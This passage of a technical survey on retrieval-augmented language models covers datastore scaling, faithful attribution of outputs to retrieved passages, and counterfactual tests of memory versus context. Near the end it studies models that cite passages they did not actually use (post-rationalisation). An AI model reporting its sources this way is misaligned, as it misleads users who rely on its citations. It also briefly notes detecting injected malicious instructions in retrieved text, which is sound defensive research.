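In the same experiments, retrieval reached a median of 91% of its largest observed gain with one datastore token per parameter. But kNN-LM's perplexity was still falling when its datastore reached about 12 tokens per parameter.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, since the 91% is a share of the best result within the range tested, not of a final limit. The fitted formula has no limit, because its last factor grows with the logarithm of R. With the fitted value of η (10⁶), the first billion tokens give a one-billion-parameter model 82% of the gain it gets from 20 billion, and each later doubling adds about 5% of what the first billion gave. The curve looks nearly flat on a linear horizontal axis but rises steadily on a logarithmic one. A formula that does level off fitted the data equally well, so the experiments can't show which is right.

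kNN-LM searches again for every token and combines up to 1,024 neighbours, so a larger datastore can supply closer matches throughout a text. A model that reads five passages gains from additional documents only if one of them replaces a less useful passage among the five. Khandelwal and colleagues also scored every token of Wikipedia articles, while the newer experiments scored only short answers. The kNN-LM base model had trained on only 0.4 tokens per parameter, and lightly trained models have the most to gain from unseen text.

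How a model uses retrieved text cannot be the whole explanation, because Shao and colleagues' models also read passages and kept improving as the datastore grew to the full 1.4 trillion tokens. Their smaller datastores were random samples of the full collection, so a small sample would often lack the page that answers a question. With Wikipedia alone, a tiny part of the collection, Llama-2 scored 34.6% on Natural Questions, the same as with the full collection. On TriviaQA, it scored 77.0% with the full collection and about 73% with Wikipedia alone.

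*Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the retrieved text contained an answer. The study used Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and searched up to 12 portions of a web collection, each with about 22 million documents. On Natural Questions, the first portion let the models answer 16% to 21% of the questions they had previously missed. The second added 3 to 4 percentage points, and after four or five portions the gains were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

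As the collection grew, the retrieved text contained the answer more often, but the models became no better at using it. Coverage of the answers is therefore a better guide than a fixed number of tokens per parameter. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* also offers no evidence for a fixed ratio, since its formula predicted equally well whether it used the datastore's absolute size or its size relative to the model.

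Ning and colleagues also say that mid-sized models benefit most, in the sense that these models needed the least extra text to catch up with the next size up. On Natural Questions, increasing the text from one portion to 12 raised accuracy by 8.4 points for the smallest model and 5.2 for the largest.

### From 3 billion parameters to frontier models

The scaling law was fitted to models of up to one billion parameters and predicted perplexity at three billion parameters with an average error of 5.3%. This is only a threefold increase in model size. Perplexity also depends mostly on the part of the formula without retrieval, so the estimated benefit of the datastore could be wrong even when the overall prediction is good.

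Experiments show that retrieval remains useful well beyond 3 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues' model had 77.8 billion, and *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 70 billion with a filtered datastore of 380 billion words. Retrieval raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 39.8% to 53.1%. The paper reports that gains persisted at 70 billion parameters. The datastore excluded passages that closely resembled the test questions.

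The exact figures from *To Memorize or to Retrieve* are not a reliable guide to frontier models. The paper's largest model was trained on 75 billion tokens, about a twentieth as much text as Fang and colleagues' largest model, and was given the results of a single search. Frontier models can write their own queries and search many times, which changes both what they find and how they use it.

The difference between likelihood and accuracy should hold at any model size, because it follows from how the two are calculated. The value of old information probably falls, in percentage points, on tests where a frontier model already gets nearly everything right from memory, but it need not fall on questions the model still gets wrong. In Astaraki and colleagues' chemistry tests, supplying the necessary passages nearly doubled the average accuracy of a group of models that included GPT-4o and Claude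 3.7 Sonnet.

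## What it takes for a retrieved item to explain an output

Testing whether retrieved items explain a model's output is harder than testing whether retrieval improves generalisation, partly because "explain" can mean several things.

Suppose a model correctly answers Lee and colleagues' question about Alabama's seven districts after retrieving two passages, one about elections that gives the number of districts and another that mentions seven states with a tax on food. A record of the two passages is the answer's provenance, but it doesn't show how the model used them. A plausible explanation is one that convinces a reader, and most readers would point to the elections passage. A faithful explanation correctly describes what caused the output, so if the model picked up "seven" from the tax passage, a faithful explanation would cite only that passage. A justification is evidence that the answer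 is true, and the elections passage is a justification even if it had no effect on the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausible explanations, which convince people, with faithful ones, which describe the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it affects a legal decision.

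They also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. If a system highlighted random content words when its answer was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users who trusted the nicer-looking highlights would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model works.

### Five conditions

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so it helps to split the explanation claim into conditions that a system can meet separately:

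1. A person can read the retrieved items.
2. The items entered the computation that produced the output.
3. Someone can measure how much each item contributed.
4. Together, the items account for most of the output.
5. A reader can see why the output follows from them.

None of these requires the answer to be true. A model that repeats a false passage can meet all five.

The easiest condition to meet is that a person can read the retrieved item. REALM and concatenation models, which take retrieved passages as part of their input, retrieve ordinary text. Guu and colleagues contrast this with earlier neural memories, whose entries were unnamed vectors. A kNN-LM entry is only a vector and a token, so developers must also record where in the corpus it came from.

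All these systems also use the items they retrieve to compute the output, but an item can make almost no difference to the result. In the example about the New Zealand rugby team, one of the four stored contexts had less than a millionth of the probability in the kNN distribution. A useful explanation therefore needs a measure of each item's contribution.

### Exact shares in kNN-LM

In kNN-LM, each neighbour's contribution follows directly from the mixing formula. Let wᵢ be the softmax weight of neighbour i, so that the weights of all the neighbours sum to 1. The final probability of token y is

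p(y) = λ Σ wᵢ δ(vᵢ, y) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y)

where δ(vᵢ, y) again picks out the neighbours that hold y. Dividing both sides by p(y) splits the whole into shares:

share of neighbour i, if it holds y = λwᵢ / p(y)

share of the base model = (1 − λ) p_LM(y) / p(y)

These shares add up to 1. Sampling from the mixture amounts to choosing between the datastore and the base model, so the share of neighbour i is the probability that y came from that neighbour, given that the output was y.

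In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the two neighbours that hold A have weights of 0.665 and 0.090, λ is 0.25, and p(A) is 0.264. These neighbours contribute 0.25 × 0.665 / 0.264 ≈ 63% and 0.25 × 0.090 / 0.264 ≈ 9% of p(A), and the base model contributes the other 28%. But B has the higher final probability, 0.286, of which 79% comes from the base model and 21% from its one neighbour. Anyone who looked only at the nearest neighbour would see an entry for A, even though B is more probable.

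*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) proposes a test in which two inputs explained by the same nearest neighbour should also get the same prediction. kNN-LM can fail this test because the base model and the other neighbours may favour different tokens for each input.

Khandelwal and colleagues print five lookups with enough detail to calculate the shares. The table uses λ = 0.25 and rounds to whole percentages.

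| Correct token | Context of the top neighbour | Final probability | Top neighbour's share | Other neighbours' share | Base model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honour | Near-copy of the Anzac Day passage | 0.27 | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| development | The same rugby team | 0.34 | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| develops | A different mushroom | 0.013 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 1998 | The same U2 concert tour | 0.62 | 38% | 1% | 61% |
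| Carmen | A theatre that staged Bizet's opera | 0.28 | 32% | 24% | 45% |

Khandelwal and colleagues picked examples in which the neighbours did much better than the base model, so these cases make the datastore look more useful than it usually is. Even so, most of the probability of "1998", the most probable token in the table, comes from the base model.

Together, the neighbours contribute more than half of a token's probability only if λp_kNN is greater than (1 − λ)p_LM. At λ = 0.25, they must give the token more than three times the probability that the base model gives it. This is impossible if the base model gives the token a probability of one third or more.

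The average share is even simpler. If the system samples y from its own distribution, the expected share of the datastore is

Σ p(y) × λp_kNN(y) / p(y) = λ Σ p_kNN(y) = λ

where the sums run over the vocabulary. So the neighbours account for a quarter of the output on average at the λ chosen for WikiText-103, and for nearly two thirds at the λ chosen for adapting a Wikipedia model to books. How much of the output the neighbours explain depends on a number that developers choose to minimise perplexity.

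Correct tokens in real text may not follow that average, but the neighbours' share of their probability doesn't look much better. In He and colleagues' test, the neighbours gave the correct token less probability than the base model did in 61% of cases. At λ = 0.25, the neighbours' share is below 25% in all of those cases.

### A thousand neighbours

An exact list of shares can still be too long to read. With 1,024 neighbours per token, a 150-token continuation comes with 153,600 retrieved entries.

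*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) describes a trade-off between complete and simple explanations. An explanation is fully faithful only if it includes every example the model consulted. Showing fewer makes it simpler but less complete, and the examples shown may even favour a different answer from the full set. The model could instead consult fewer examples, but this may make its predictions worse. In kNN-LM, the weights make the omission measurable, so a display could show the three largest contributors and the exact combined share of the rest.

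A short list of retrieved entries leaves out more when the weight is spread over many entries. Cao and colleagues measured the top token's share of the kNN distribution, which averaged 93% with GPT-2 Large and about 50% with the smallest GPT-2. These averages do not show how many stored entries contributed. The 93% could come from one entry, or from a thousand entries that all hold the same word and contribute about 0.09% each.

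Temperature also affects how many sources an explanation has. In the rugby example, raising the temperature from 1 to 10 would cut the top entry's weight from about 8,300 times that of the next one to about 2.5 times, so the explanation would have many sources instead of one dominant source. Cao and colleagues used a temperature of 13 with GPT-2 Large in their kNN-LM tests.

Li and colleagues built NEST, a system that gives a source for a whole phrase. It first mixes the base model's next-token distribution with one from the retrieved neighbours and picks a token, much as kNN-LM does. If the search looks reliable enough, NEST takes the highest-weighted neighbour that holds that token and copies the words that follow it in the source. It then checks the copied words against the mixed distribution and drops everything from the first rejected word onwards. The reader gets one passage for several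 words, which is much easier to check. But this attribution leaves out the base model's contribution and any other neighbours that helped to select the first word.

### The unexplained distance

The weights come from distances between vectors of 1,024 numbers, and nobody has assigned meanings to those numbers. The formula fully explains how the weights become a probability, but not why one context is closer than another. Khandelwal and colleagues describe the network's notion of similarity as "implicit".

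*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) points out that neighbours can mislead people when the distance measure doesn't match human intuition. In the rugby example, the context with the longest matching phrase got almost no weight. This suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording, but that is a guess from reading the results.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that naming the neighbours is not enough to explain an output when each item has hundreds of features. In their example, the nearest neighbour of a handwritten 4 is another 4, but that does not reveal which parts of the image mattered. Changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels is enough to make the system classify it as a 9, and those pixels show where the difference lies.

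They also study "sufficient reasons", which are sets of features that guarantee the classification whatever values the other features take. In one example, each input is three binary digits, and only 011, 101 and 111 are positive. The last digit of 000 is a sufficient reason for its negative classification, because every input that ends in 0 is negative.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Barceló and colleagues still computed explanations in under two minutes for systems with a single neighbour, hundreds of features and thousands of stored points. kNN-LM uses 1,024 neighbours and over 100 million stored points, and it combines weights instead of taking a majority vote. A list of important vector positions would also mean nothing to a reader, so an explanation would have to identify the words in the context that made the retrieved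 entry similar.

### Shares of documents in REALM

REALM has a different sum, over documents, so it allows a similar calculation. Dividing each document's term in the sum by the total gives its posterior, the same quantity that appears in REALM's training rule:

p(z | x, y) = p(y | z, x) p(z | x) / p(y | x)

In the earlier two-document example, the retriever gave document A a weight of 0.6 and document B 0.4, but A accounted for only 16% of the probability of the correct answer, and B for 84%. Listing the sources in retrieval order would therefore be misleading, and ordering them by posterior probability would correct this by putting B first.

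Guu and colleagues give an example in which the model must fill in the word "Fermat" in a sentence explaining that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a ____ prime. According to one retrieved document, 257 is a Fermat prime, so a regular polygon with 257 sides is constructible. With this document, the encoder gave "Fermat" a probability of 1.0 (rounded). Summed over eight candidate documents, the probability was 0.129.

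The document's share of the output is p(z | x) × 1.0 / 0.129, where p(z | x) is the probability the retriever gave the document. The paper does not report p(z | x), but it can be at most about 0.129, because no term in the sum can exceed the total. The document's share would be 100% if p(z | x) were 0.129, and about 39% if it were 0.05. In either case, the retriever put most of its probability on candidates that helped much less.

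The example is often read as a comparison with BERT, which gave "Fermat" a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. That probability looks more extreme than it is because "Fermat" consists of three tokens and the model multiplies their probabilities. The geometric mean is about 0.00002 per token. BERT was also trained differently, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the document.

A more serious limit of REALM's shares, which divide the output exactly among documents, is that they do not separate a document's effect from that of the encoder's weights. Suppose the encoder gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 both with document B and with no document. B's posterior share is still 0.84, even though its text added nothing. REALM's "Thatcher" error, which persisted after a change of Wikipedia copy, shows that the encoder stores some answers in its weights.

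Retrieval utility, the change in the answer's log-probability when the model is given the document instead of an empty one, helps to fill this gap. In the case just described, B's utility would be zero. An explanation needs both the posterior, to show which document the answer's probability came from, and the utility, to show whether that document's text made the answer more likely.

The same method works for RAG. It gives either one set of shares for the whole answer or a new set for every token, depending on the version of RAG.

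### Why joint reading has no exact split

A concatenation model computes p(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ) in one run. Its attention layers combine words from different passages with each other and with the question, and later layers process the results again. The model never adds up separate contributions from each passage, so its computation does not directly give each passage's share of the prediction.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 without passages, 0.1 with either of two passages alone, and 0.9 with both. This could happen if each passage contained half of the information needed to answer the question. Starting with both passages, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.8. If each passage were credited with the drop caused by removing it, the credits would add up to 1.6, twice the actual gain from having both.

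Now suppose the two passages contain the same fact. The probability is 0.1 with neither passage and 0.9 with either or both. Removing either one leaves it at 0.9, so the same method gives neither any credit, although together they raised the probability by 0.8.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, give credits that do add up. A passage's credit is the gain from adding it, averaged over every possible order of adding the passages. In both cases here, each passage gets 0.4. That division is fair, but it doesn't distinguish the case where the model needed both passages from the case where it needed only one. The calculation also requires running the model on every combination of passages, which means 1,024 runs for ten passages.

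*TokenShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for individual context tokens, using a kNN model built from the language model's internal states. The values describe that kNN model, which may not behave exactly like the language model.

RETRO's attention gives each retrieved token a weight, but that weight may not show how much the token affected the output. The weights apply to vectors inside the network, and many later steps separate them from the final probabilities. Jacovi and Goldberg cite attention as a mechanism that researchers assumed was interpretable by design, an assumption that later work cast doubt on. Li and colleagues conclude that adding passages to the prompt does not guarantee faithful attribution, while kNN-LM's attribution is more direct.

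| Condition | kNN-LM | REALM and RAG | Concatenation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items are readable | Yes, with links to the source text | Yes | Yes |
| Items enter the computation | Yes | Yes, but the encoder may ignore them | Yes, but the network may ignore them |
| Contributions are measurable | Exactly, for each neighbour and the base model | Exactly between documents, but each share includes the effect of the weights | No exact split |
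| Items account for most of the output | Only if λ is high or the neighbours strongly favour the token | Unclear from the shares alone | Unclear without experiments |
| A reader can see why the output follows | The sum is clear, but the distances are not | Often plausible from the text, but the encoder is opaque | Often plausible from the text, but the network is opaque |

Retrieved items' contributions are easiest to measure in architectures that are not the best at answering questions. In kNN-LM, each retrieved item's share of a prediction can be calculated exactly because the model only adds the items' contributions together, but this also prevents it from combining two facts.

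### The case for explanation by example

People often explain decisions by pointing to similar cases. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) gives the example of doctors who cite case studies to support a treatment. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) adds that when a prediction is wrong, its neighbours often give a clue to what is wrong with the data or the distance measure.

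Papernot and McDaniel (2018) made one of the best-known cases for explaining a prediction by its nearest training examples in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. A standard image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball", an error that earlier work had linked to skin colour. The ten nearest training images labelled "basketball" showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest images with that label showed white tennis players, with green backgrounds and white clothes like those in the photograph. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the original label.

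The neighbours did not establish what caused the prediction, although the example is persuasive. They resembled the photograph in several ways at once, including the ball, the position of the arms, the clothes and, in most cases, skin colour. Cropping the image gave better evidence that the ball was the cause. The search also covered only images with the predicted label, so it could not have returned evidence for a different label. The example involved only one image and did not test whether the neighbours helped people understand the classifier.

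In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one case, BERT wrongly found a contradiction between a sentence about a man in white and orange jumping into the air and a sentence about his feet being off the ground. The four nearest training examples all mentioned colours and were labelled "contradiction". A separate method that finds influential words also picked out the colours.

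Retraining on a more varied set of examples fixed that error but created another. The neighbours now suggested that BERT associated the word "not" with contradiction, and its accuracy had dropped by 10% on sentences that contained a negation but did follow from the first sentence. The researchers also deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training examples. They found 73% of the wrong labels by comparing BERT's predictions with the labels of the nearest neighbours, and 84% of the examples they flagged this way were mislabelled.

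This is good evidence that neighbours help developers find problems, but weaker evidence that they explain individual predictions. Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that their search retrieved most often and retrained BERT. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing random examples. The frequently retrieved examples therefore mattered to the model's overall performance, but the test did not link particular neighbours to particular predictions.

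Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, tested whether a network's predictions on images depend on their nearest neighbours in the training data. They removed the nearest neighbours of each test image and retrained the network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at most 1% of predictions changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, about a fifth changed, but removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one. A single image out of 50,000 is unlikely to have determined the prediction in a fifth of cases. Random variation between training runs is a likelier cause, but the paper has no comparison with networks retrained on the full data.

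In all these studies, the network made its prediction from its weights, and the researchers looked up neighbours afterwards. There is a stronger case that kNN-LM's neighbours explain its output, because they are part of the calculation. Su and colleagues recommend a similar design for classification, in which a simple method, such as nearest neighbours, makes the final decision using a network's internal vectors. Accuracy was mostly similar to the original network's. They note that the examples explain the simple method's decision, not what the original network would have done.

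### What neighbours do for users

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether seeing nearest neighbours helps people predict what a classifier will do. The 149 participants looked at photographs and guessed whether the classifier would label each one as related to baseball. After a first round of 20 photographs, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours. In the final round, this group predicted the classifier's label correctly for an average of 14.3 photographs out of 20, compared with 12.8 for the group without neighbours.

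The gain was statistically clear, but its practical value is doubtful. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each round, so someone who labelled the photographs correctly and assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 14.

Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. In the final round, their own labels were right about 93% of the time, compared with about 98% for people who didn't see neighbours. For one photograph, accuracy was 56% with neighbours and 99% without. The researchers had chosen photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the wrong category, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

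The neighbours in this study were not a faithful explanation either. The search for them used a two-dimensional map of the photographs, while the classifier used 4,096 features and did not use the neighbours. The neighbours still improved people's predictions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary example.

Another user study, *EUCA* (2021), suggests why similar examples are so convincing. Participants understood the examples at once and compared them with the case at hand. The examples did not reveal how the system had reached its decision, but participants imagined their own explanation of it. One said that the examples created trust "on an emotional level". Both studies involved classifiers, not language models, but readers who see a relevant passage beside an answer may likewise imagine how the system produced it and trust the answer too readily.

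### An exact share is not a reason

Even a perfect measurement of contributions leaves some "why" questions open. People often want to know why a system chose one answer over another, and shares of the winning answer can mislead them about that. In the example with A and B, the datastore has a 21% share of the winner, B. But the difference between the two final probabilities is

p(B) − p(A) = 0.25 × (0.245 − 0.755) + 0.75 × (0.30 − 0.10) ≈ −0.128 + 0.150 = 0.022

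The datastore favoured A by 0.128, and the base model favoured B by 0.150. The combined model therefore predicted B despite the retrieved items, although one of them contributed to B's probability. An explanation of why it predicted B rather than A has to include the neighbours that supported A, even though they added nothing to B's probability.

A retrieved entry can also make a word more probable without being evidence that the word is correct. The datastore's entry for "develops" came from a passage about a morel, while the sentence to complete was about a different mushroom, *Mycena maculata*. The morel entry accounts for 60% of the word's probability, but it shows only that a similar sentence once continued with that word, not how *Mycena maculata* changes with age. The entry for "1998" is better because it gives the dates of the same U2 tour, so it also supports the answer.

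The retrieved contexts only partly explain the prediction "Carmen". The sentence was about a singer who performed as Micaela in an opera by Bizet. The top entry names *Carmen* as an opera by Bizet, but Bizet wrote others. Micaela identifies the opera because she is a character in *Carmen*, but none of the stored contexts that Khandelwal and colleagues print mentions her. The base model's 45% share may reflect that knowledge or only that "Carmen" often follows "Bizet's", and we can't tell which from the shares.

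## Testing whether the retrieved text produced the answer

A model that reads retrieved passages doesn't show exactly how much each one contributed to its answer, so researchers have to measure this by experiment. They can remove a passage, replace it with a different one, or change the model's internal vectors, and see whether the answer changes. These experiments can give different results for the same answer, because a passage can determine the answer even when the model could have produced it without that passage.

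### Removing a passage

The simplest test, usually called leave-one-out, is to delete one passage, keep the question and the original answer fixed, and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls. If deleting the passage about elections lowers the probability of "seven" from 0.8 to 0.2, the drop is 1.39 nats.

*MaxShapley* (2025) points out that leave-one-out gives too little credit to two passages that contain the same fact. Shapley values give each passage half the credit because they follow two rules listed in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025): the credits must add up to the total value, and passages that contribute equally to every combination must get equal credit.

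Information stored in the model's parameters can also duplicate a passage. If the parameters already encode that Alabama has seven districts, deleting the only passage with that number may not change the answer. Shapley values do not solve this problem, because they divide only the improvement over the model's answer without passages, and here there is none.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many random sets of sentences instead of one at a time. For each set, they calculate the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. They then fit a linear formula to the results:

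log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was deleted, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method pushes small weights to zero because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences.

Random deletion partly solves the problem of duplicates. Suppose p is 0.9 when either or both of two sentences are present and 0.1 when neither is. In log-odds, these are +2.2 and −2.2, so adding one sentence raises the result by 4.4 when the other is missing and by nothing when it is present. Both situations are equally common, so each sentence gets a weight of about 2.2 before any shrinking. However, if ten sentences contain the same fact, deleting one matters only when the other nine are also missing, which happens in one random set out of 512. Each sentence's weight would then be close to zero,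 while its Shapley value would be a tenth of the total.

With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and text similarity at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. It also ranked malicious instructions hidden in the text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Removal tests suit this task because the model would rarely have produced the attacker's answer from memory.

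*TokenShapley* avoids running the language model repeatedly. It turns the supplied text into a small kNN-LM datastore with one entry per token, then searches it using the question and the answer so far as the query. A set of entries has a value of 1 if those nearest to the query vote for the answer's next token, and 0 otherwise. This rule is simple enough that Shapley values can be calculated exactly, in time that grows at most with the square of the number of tokens.

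On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the passage behind each short answer, TokenShapley picked the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama-3, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal vectors. ContextCite did better on news summaries, where removing the sentences it chose lowered the summary's log-probability by an average of 1.38, compared with 1.01 for TokenShapley's choices. TokenShapley seems better suited to finding where a text states the answer, and ContextCite to finding the text the model relied on to repeat it.

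### Replacing what the passage says

Replacing the answer in a passage avoids one weakness of removing the passage. If the model repeats the new answer, it must have used the passage, even if it could have answered correctly from memory.

Izacard and colleagues tested this by swapping the whole index. They fine-tuned Atlas on the 2017 answers to questions whose answers had changed by 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for. With a Wikipedia index from 2017, Atlas gave the 2017 answer 57.7% of the time and the 2020 answer 1.5% of the time. When they swapped in a 2020 index without retraining, it gave the 2020 answer 53.1% of the time. Like the earlier test of RAG with world leaders, this is strong evidence that the index determined many of the answers. It does not show which passage produced a particular answer, because a new index changes both which passages are retrieved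 and what they contain.

Editing a single fact gives a more precise test. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) describes an early version, in which researchers replaced the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. The usual measure is the memorisation ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer, and pₛ is the share for which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 15 questions out of 100, the substitute to 60 and something else to 25, the ratio is 20%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for FiD trained with several passages per question.

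The choice of substitute can affect the result. In the 2021 experiments, when text replaced a number in the passage, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions whose answers had appeared in its training data. A name makes no sense as the answer to a question about a date, so the model may have ignored the edited passage even if it would have relied on the original.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory when the retrieved passages also contain the answer. They took factual questions that a model had answered with a number, usually a date, that appeared in the retrieved passages. They then replaced the number throughout the passages and asked again. If the model repeated the old number, they counted the answer as coming from memory. In the main test, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they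 could classify, across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The size of the edit cannot have affected how the model produced its original answer, so the rising percentages show that the test partly measures how readily a model accepts an implausible date. The smallest edits probably give the best estimate, though even these could cause a model to stop using a passage it had previously used.

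Abbas and colleagues first edited the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" might have taken the year from the title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest Qwen model's output also included both the passage's edited number and the original, with a statement that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20%, so the estimate depends on how one classifies answers that show clear signs of both sources.

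What a model learned in training can also affect an answer without supplying it. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that models did worse on documents about fictitious people and things than on the original versions. But when two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models got a fictitious version wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 0.5% to 3.7% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. Familiar names apparently helped the models reason about a document, and counting how often they repeated the original answer would not detect that effect.

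### Tracing the answer inside Atlas

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, combined replacement with changes inside the network. They gave Atlas a true statement, such as "The capital of Iran is Tehran", and a false version with "Rome" in place of "Tehran". They then ran the true version again, but inserted the internal vector for one word at one layer from the false version. The outcome was

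Y = log [P(false answer) / P(true answer)]

If inserting the vector for "Rome" raises Y, that vector helps carry the false answer to the output. Repeating this for different words and layers shows where the model's answer comes from.

The words that stated the answer had by far the largest effect. When Farahani and Johansson added noise to the vectors for the subject ("Iran") or the relation ("the capital of"), Atlas became less likely to copy the false answer. The subject and relation words had most of their effect in the early layers, and the answer words became more important later. This suggests that Atlas first determines whether a passage is relevant and then extracts the answer.

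Its judgement of relevance could be crude. The table shows how Atlas answered the question "What is the capital of Sweden?" with different passages.

| Passage | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Milan | 0.95 |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Milan | 0.98 |

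The last passage doesn't mention a capital, yet Atlas copied "Milan" from it with even more confidence than from the passage that described Milan as the capital of Sweden. The last passage caused the answer, seemingly through the shared word "Sweden" alone, but contained no evidence for it.

The experiment covered only questions that Atlas could answer both with and without a passage, and most of the passages were short template sentences. Farahani and Johansson found similar patterns with passages from Atlas's own retriever. But Atlas was trained extensively with retrieval, so a general-purpose model given passages in its prompt may work differently.

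### Signs of memory and signs of error

It is harder to tell reading from remembering when the passage and the model's memory agree. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference in the model's internal vectors. They ran a model with and without a passage and subtracted one vector from the other at several layers. They then measured how far the difference pointed in a direction chosen using other examples:

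shift = (h_with − h_without) · v

Here h is the vector at the last token and v is the chosen direction. A classifier used these shifts to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random passage from the training data above a random other passage, so 0.5 is guessing. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, while simpler tests based on the probability of the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

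These results do not show which source a model used for any particular answer. A model can read a passage carefully even if it saw the same passage in training, and Yu and colleagues say that their method cannot certify the source of an individual output.

The labels are also a problem. The passages labelled as training data came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the others came from after February 2018. Llama-3.1's knowledge extends to December 2023, so it may well have trained on many of the newer passages too. The classifier may therefore have learned to separate older text from newer text. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUC by at most 0.06 but did not rule out an effect of date. On MIMIR, another benchmark with Wikipedia text, the method did no better than guessing.

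In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied errors by comparing 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama-3 8B on each of three multi-step question sets. They used circuit tracing, which estimates how much each token's internal vectors contribute to later ones, and drew the results as a graph. Correct answers tended to have longer chains of influence, spread over more tokens. When the model answered incorrectly, it did less processing of the question in its early layers.

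On average, a classifier based on these graphs was 11.53% more accurate at spotting wrong answers than the model was when asked to judge its own answers. Guo and colleagues also increased attention within the question and reduced early attention to the passages. On 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages, this raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%. This supports their account of the errors, although they tested the change on the same set of questions they had used to diagnose the problem.

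Guo and colleagues say their classifier detects unfaithful answers, but its labels record only whether each answer was correct. A correct answer from the model's memory would be labelled faithful, and a wrong answer copied exactly from a misleading passage would be labelled unfaithful. The graphs are also approximations, because the method replaces parts of the network with simpler components and holds the attention weights fixed. The study is more informative about why models misuse evidence than about which source they used.

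### A citation can be correct but unfaithful

Many assistants cite passages beside their statements. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped cause it. A model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that answer, and then cite a passage that supports it. The paper calls this kind of correct but unfaithful citation post-rationalisation.

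The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations. After collecting its cited answers, they took cited phrases, usually two to four tokens long, added them to other documents, and asked the same questions again. When the model repeated a phrase, they checked whether it now cited the altered document.

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
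|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Document cited for another statement | 55% |

This is good evidence that matching words can lead the model to cite a document, especially one on the right topic. However, the abstract's statement that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness overstates the result. The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The model could also have taken the answer from the original passage and cited the altered one as additional support.

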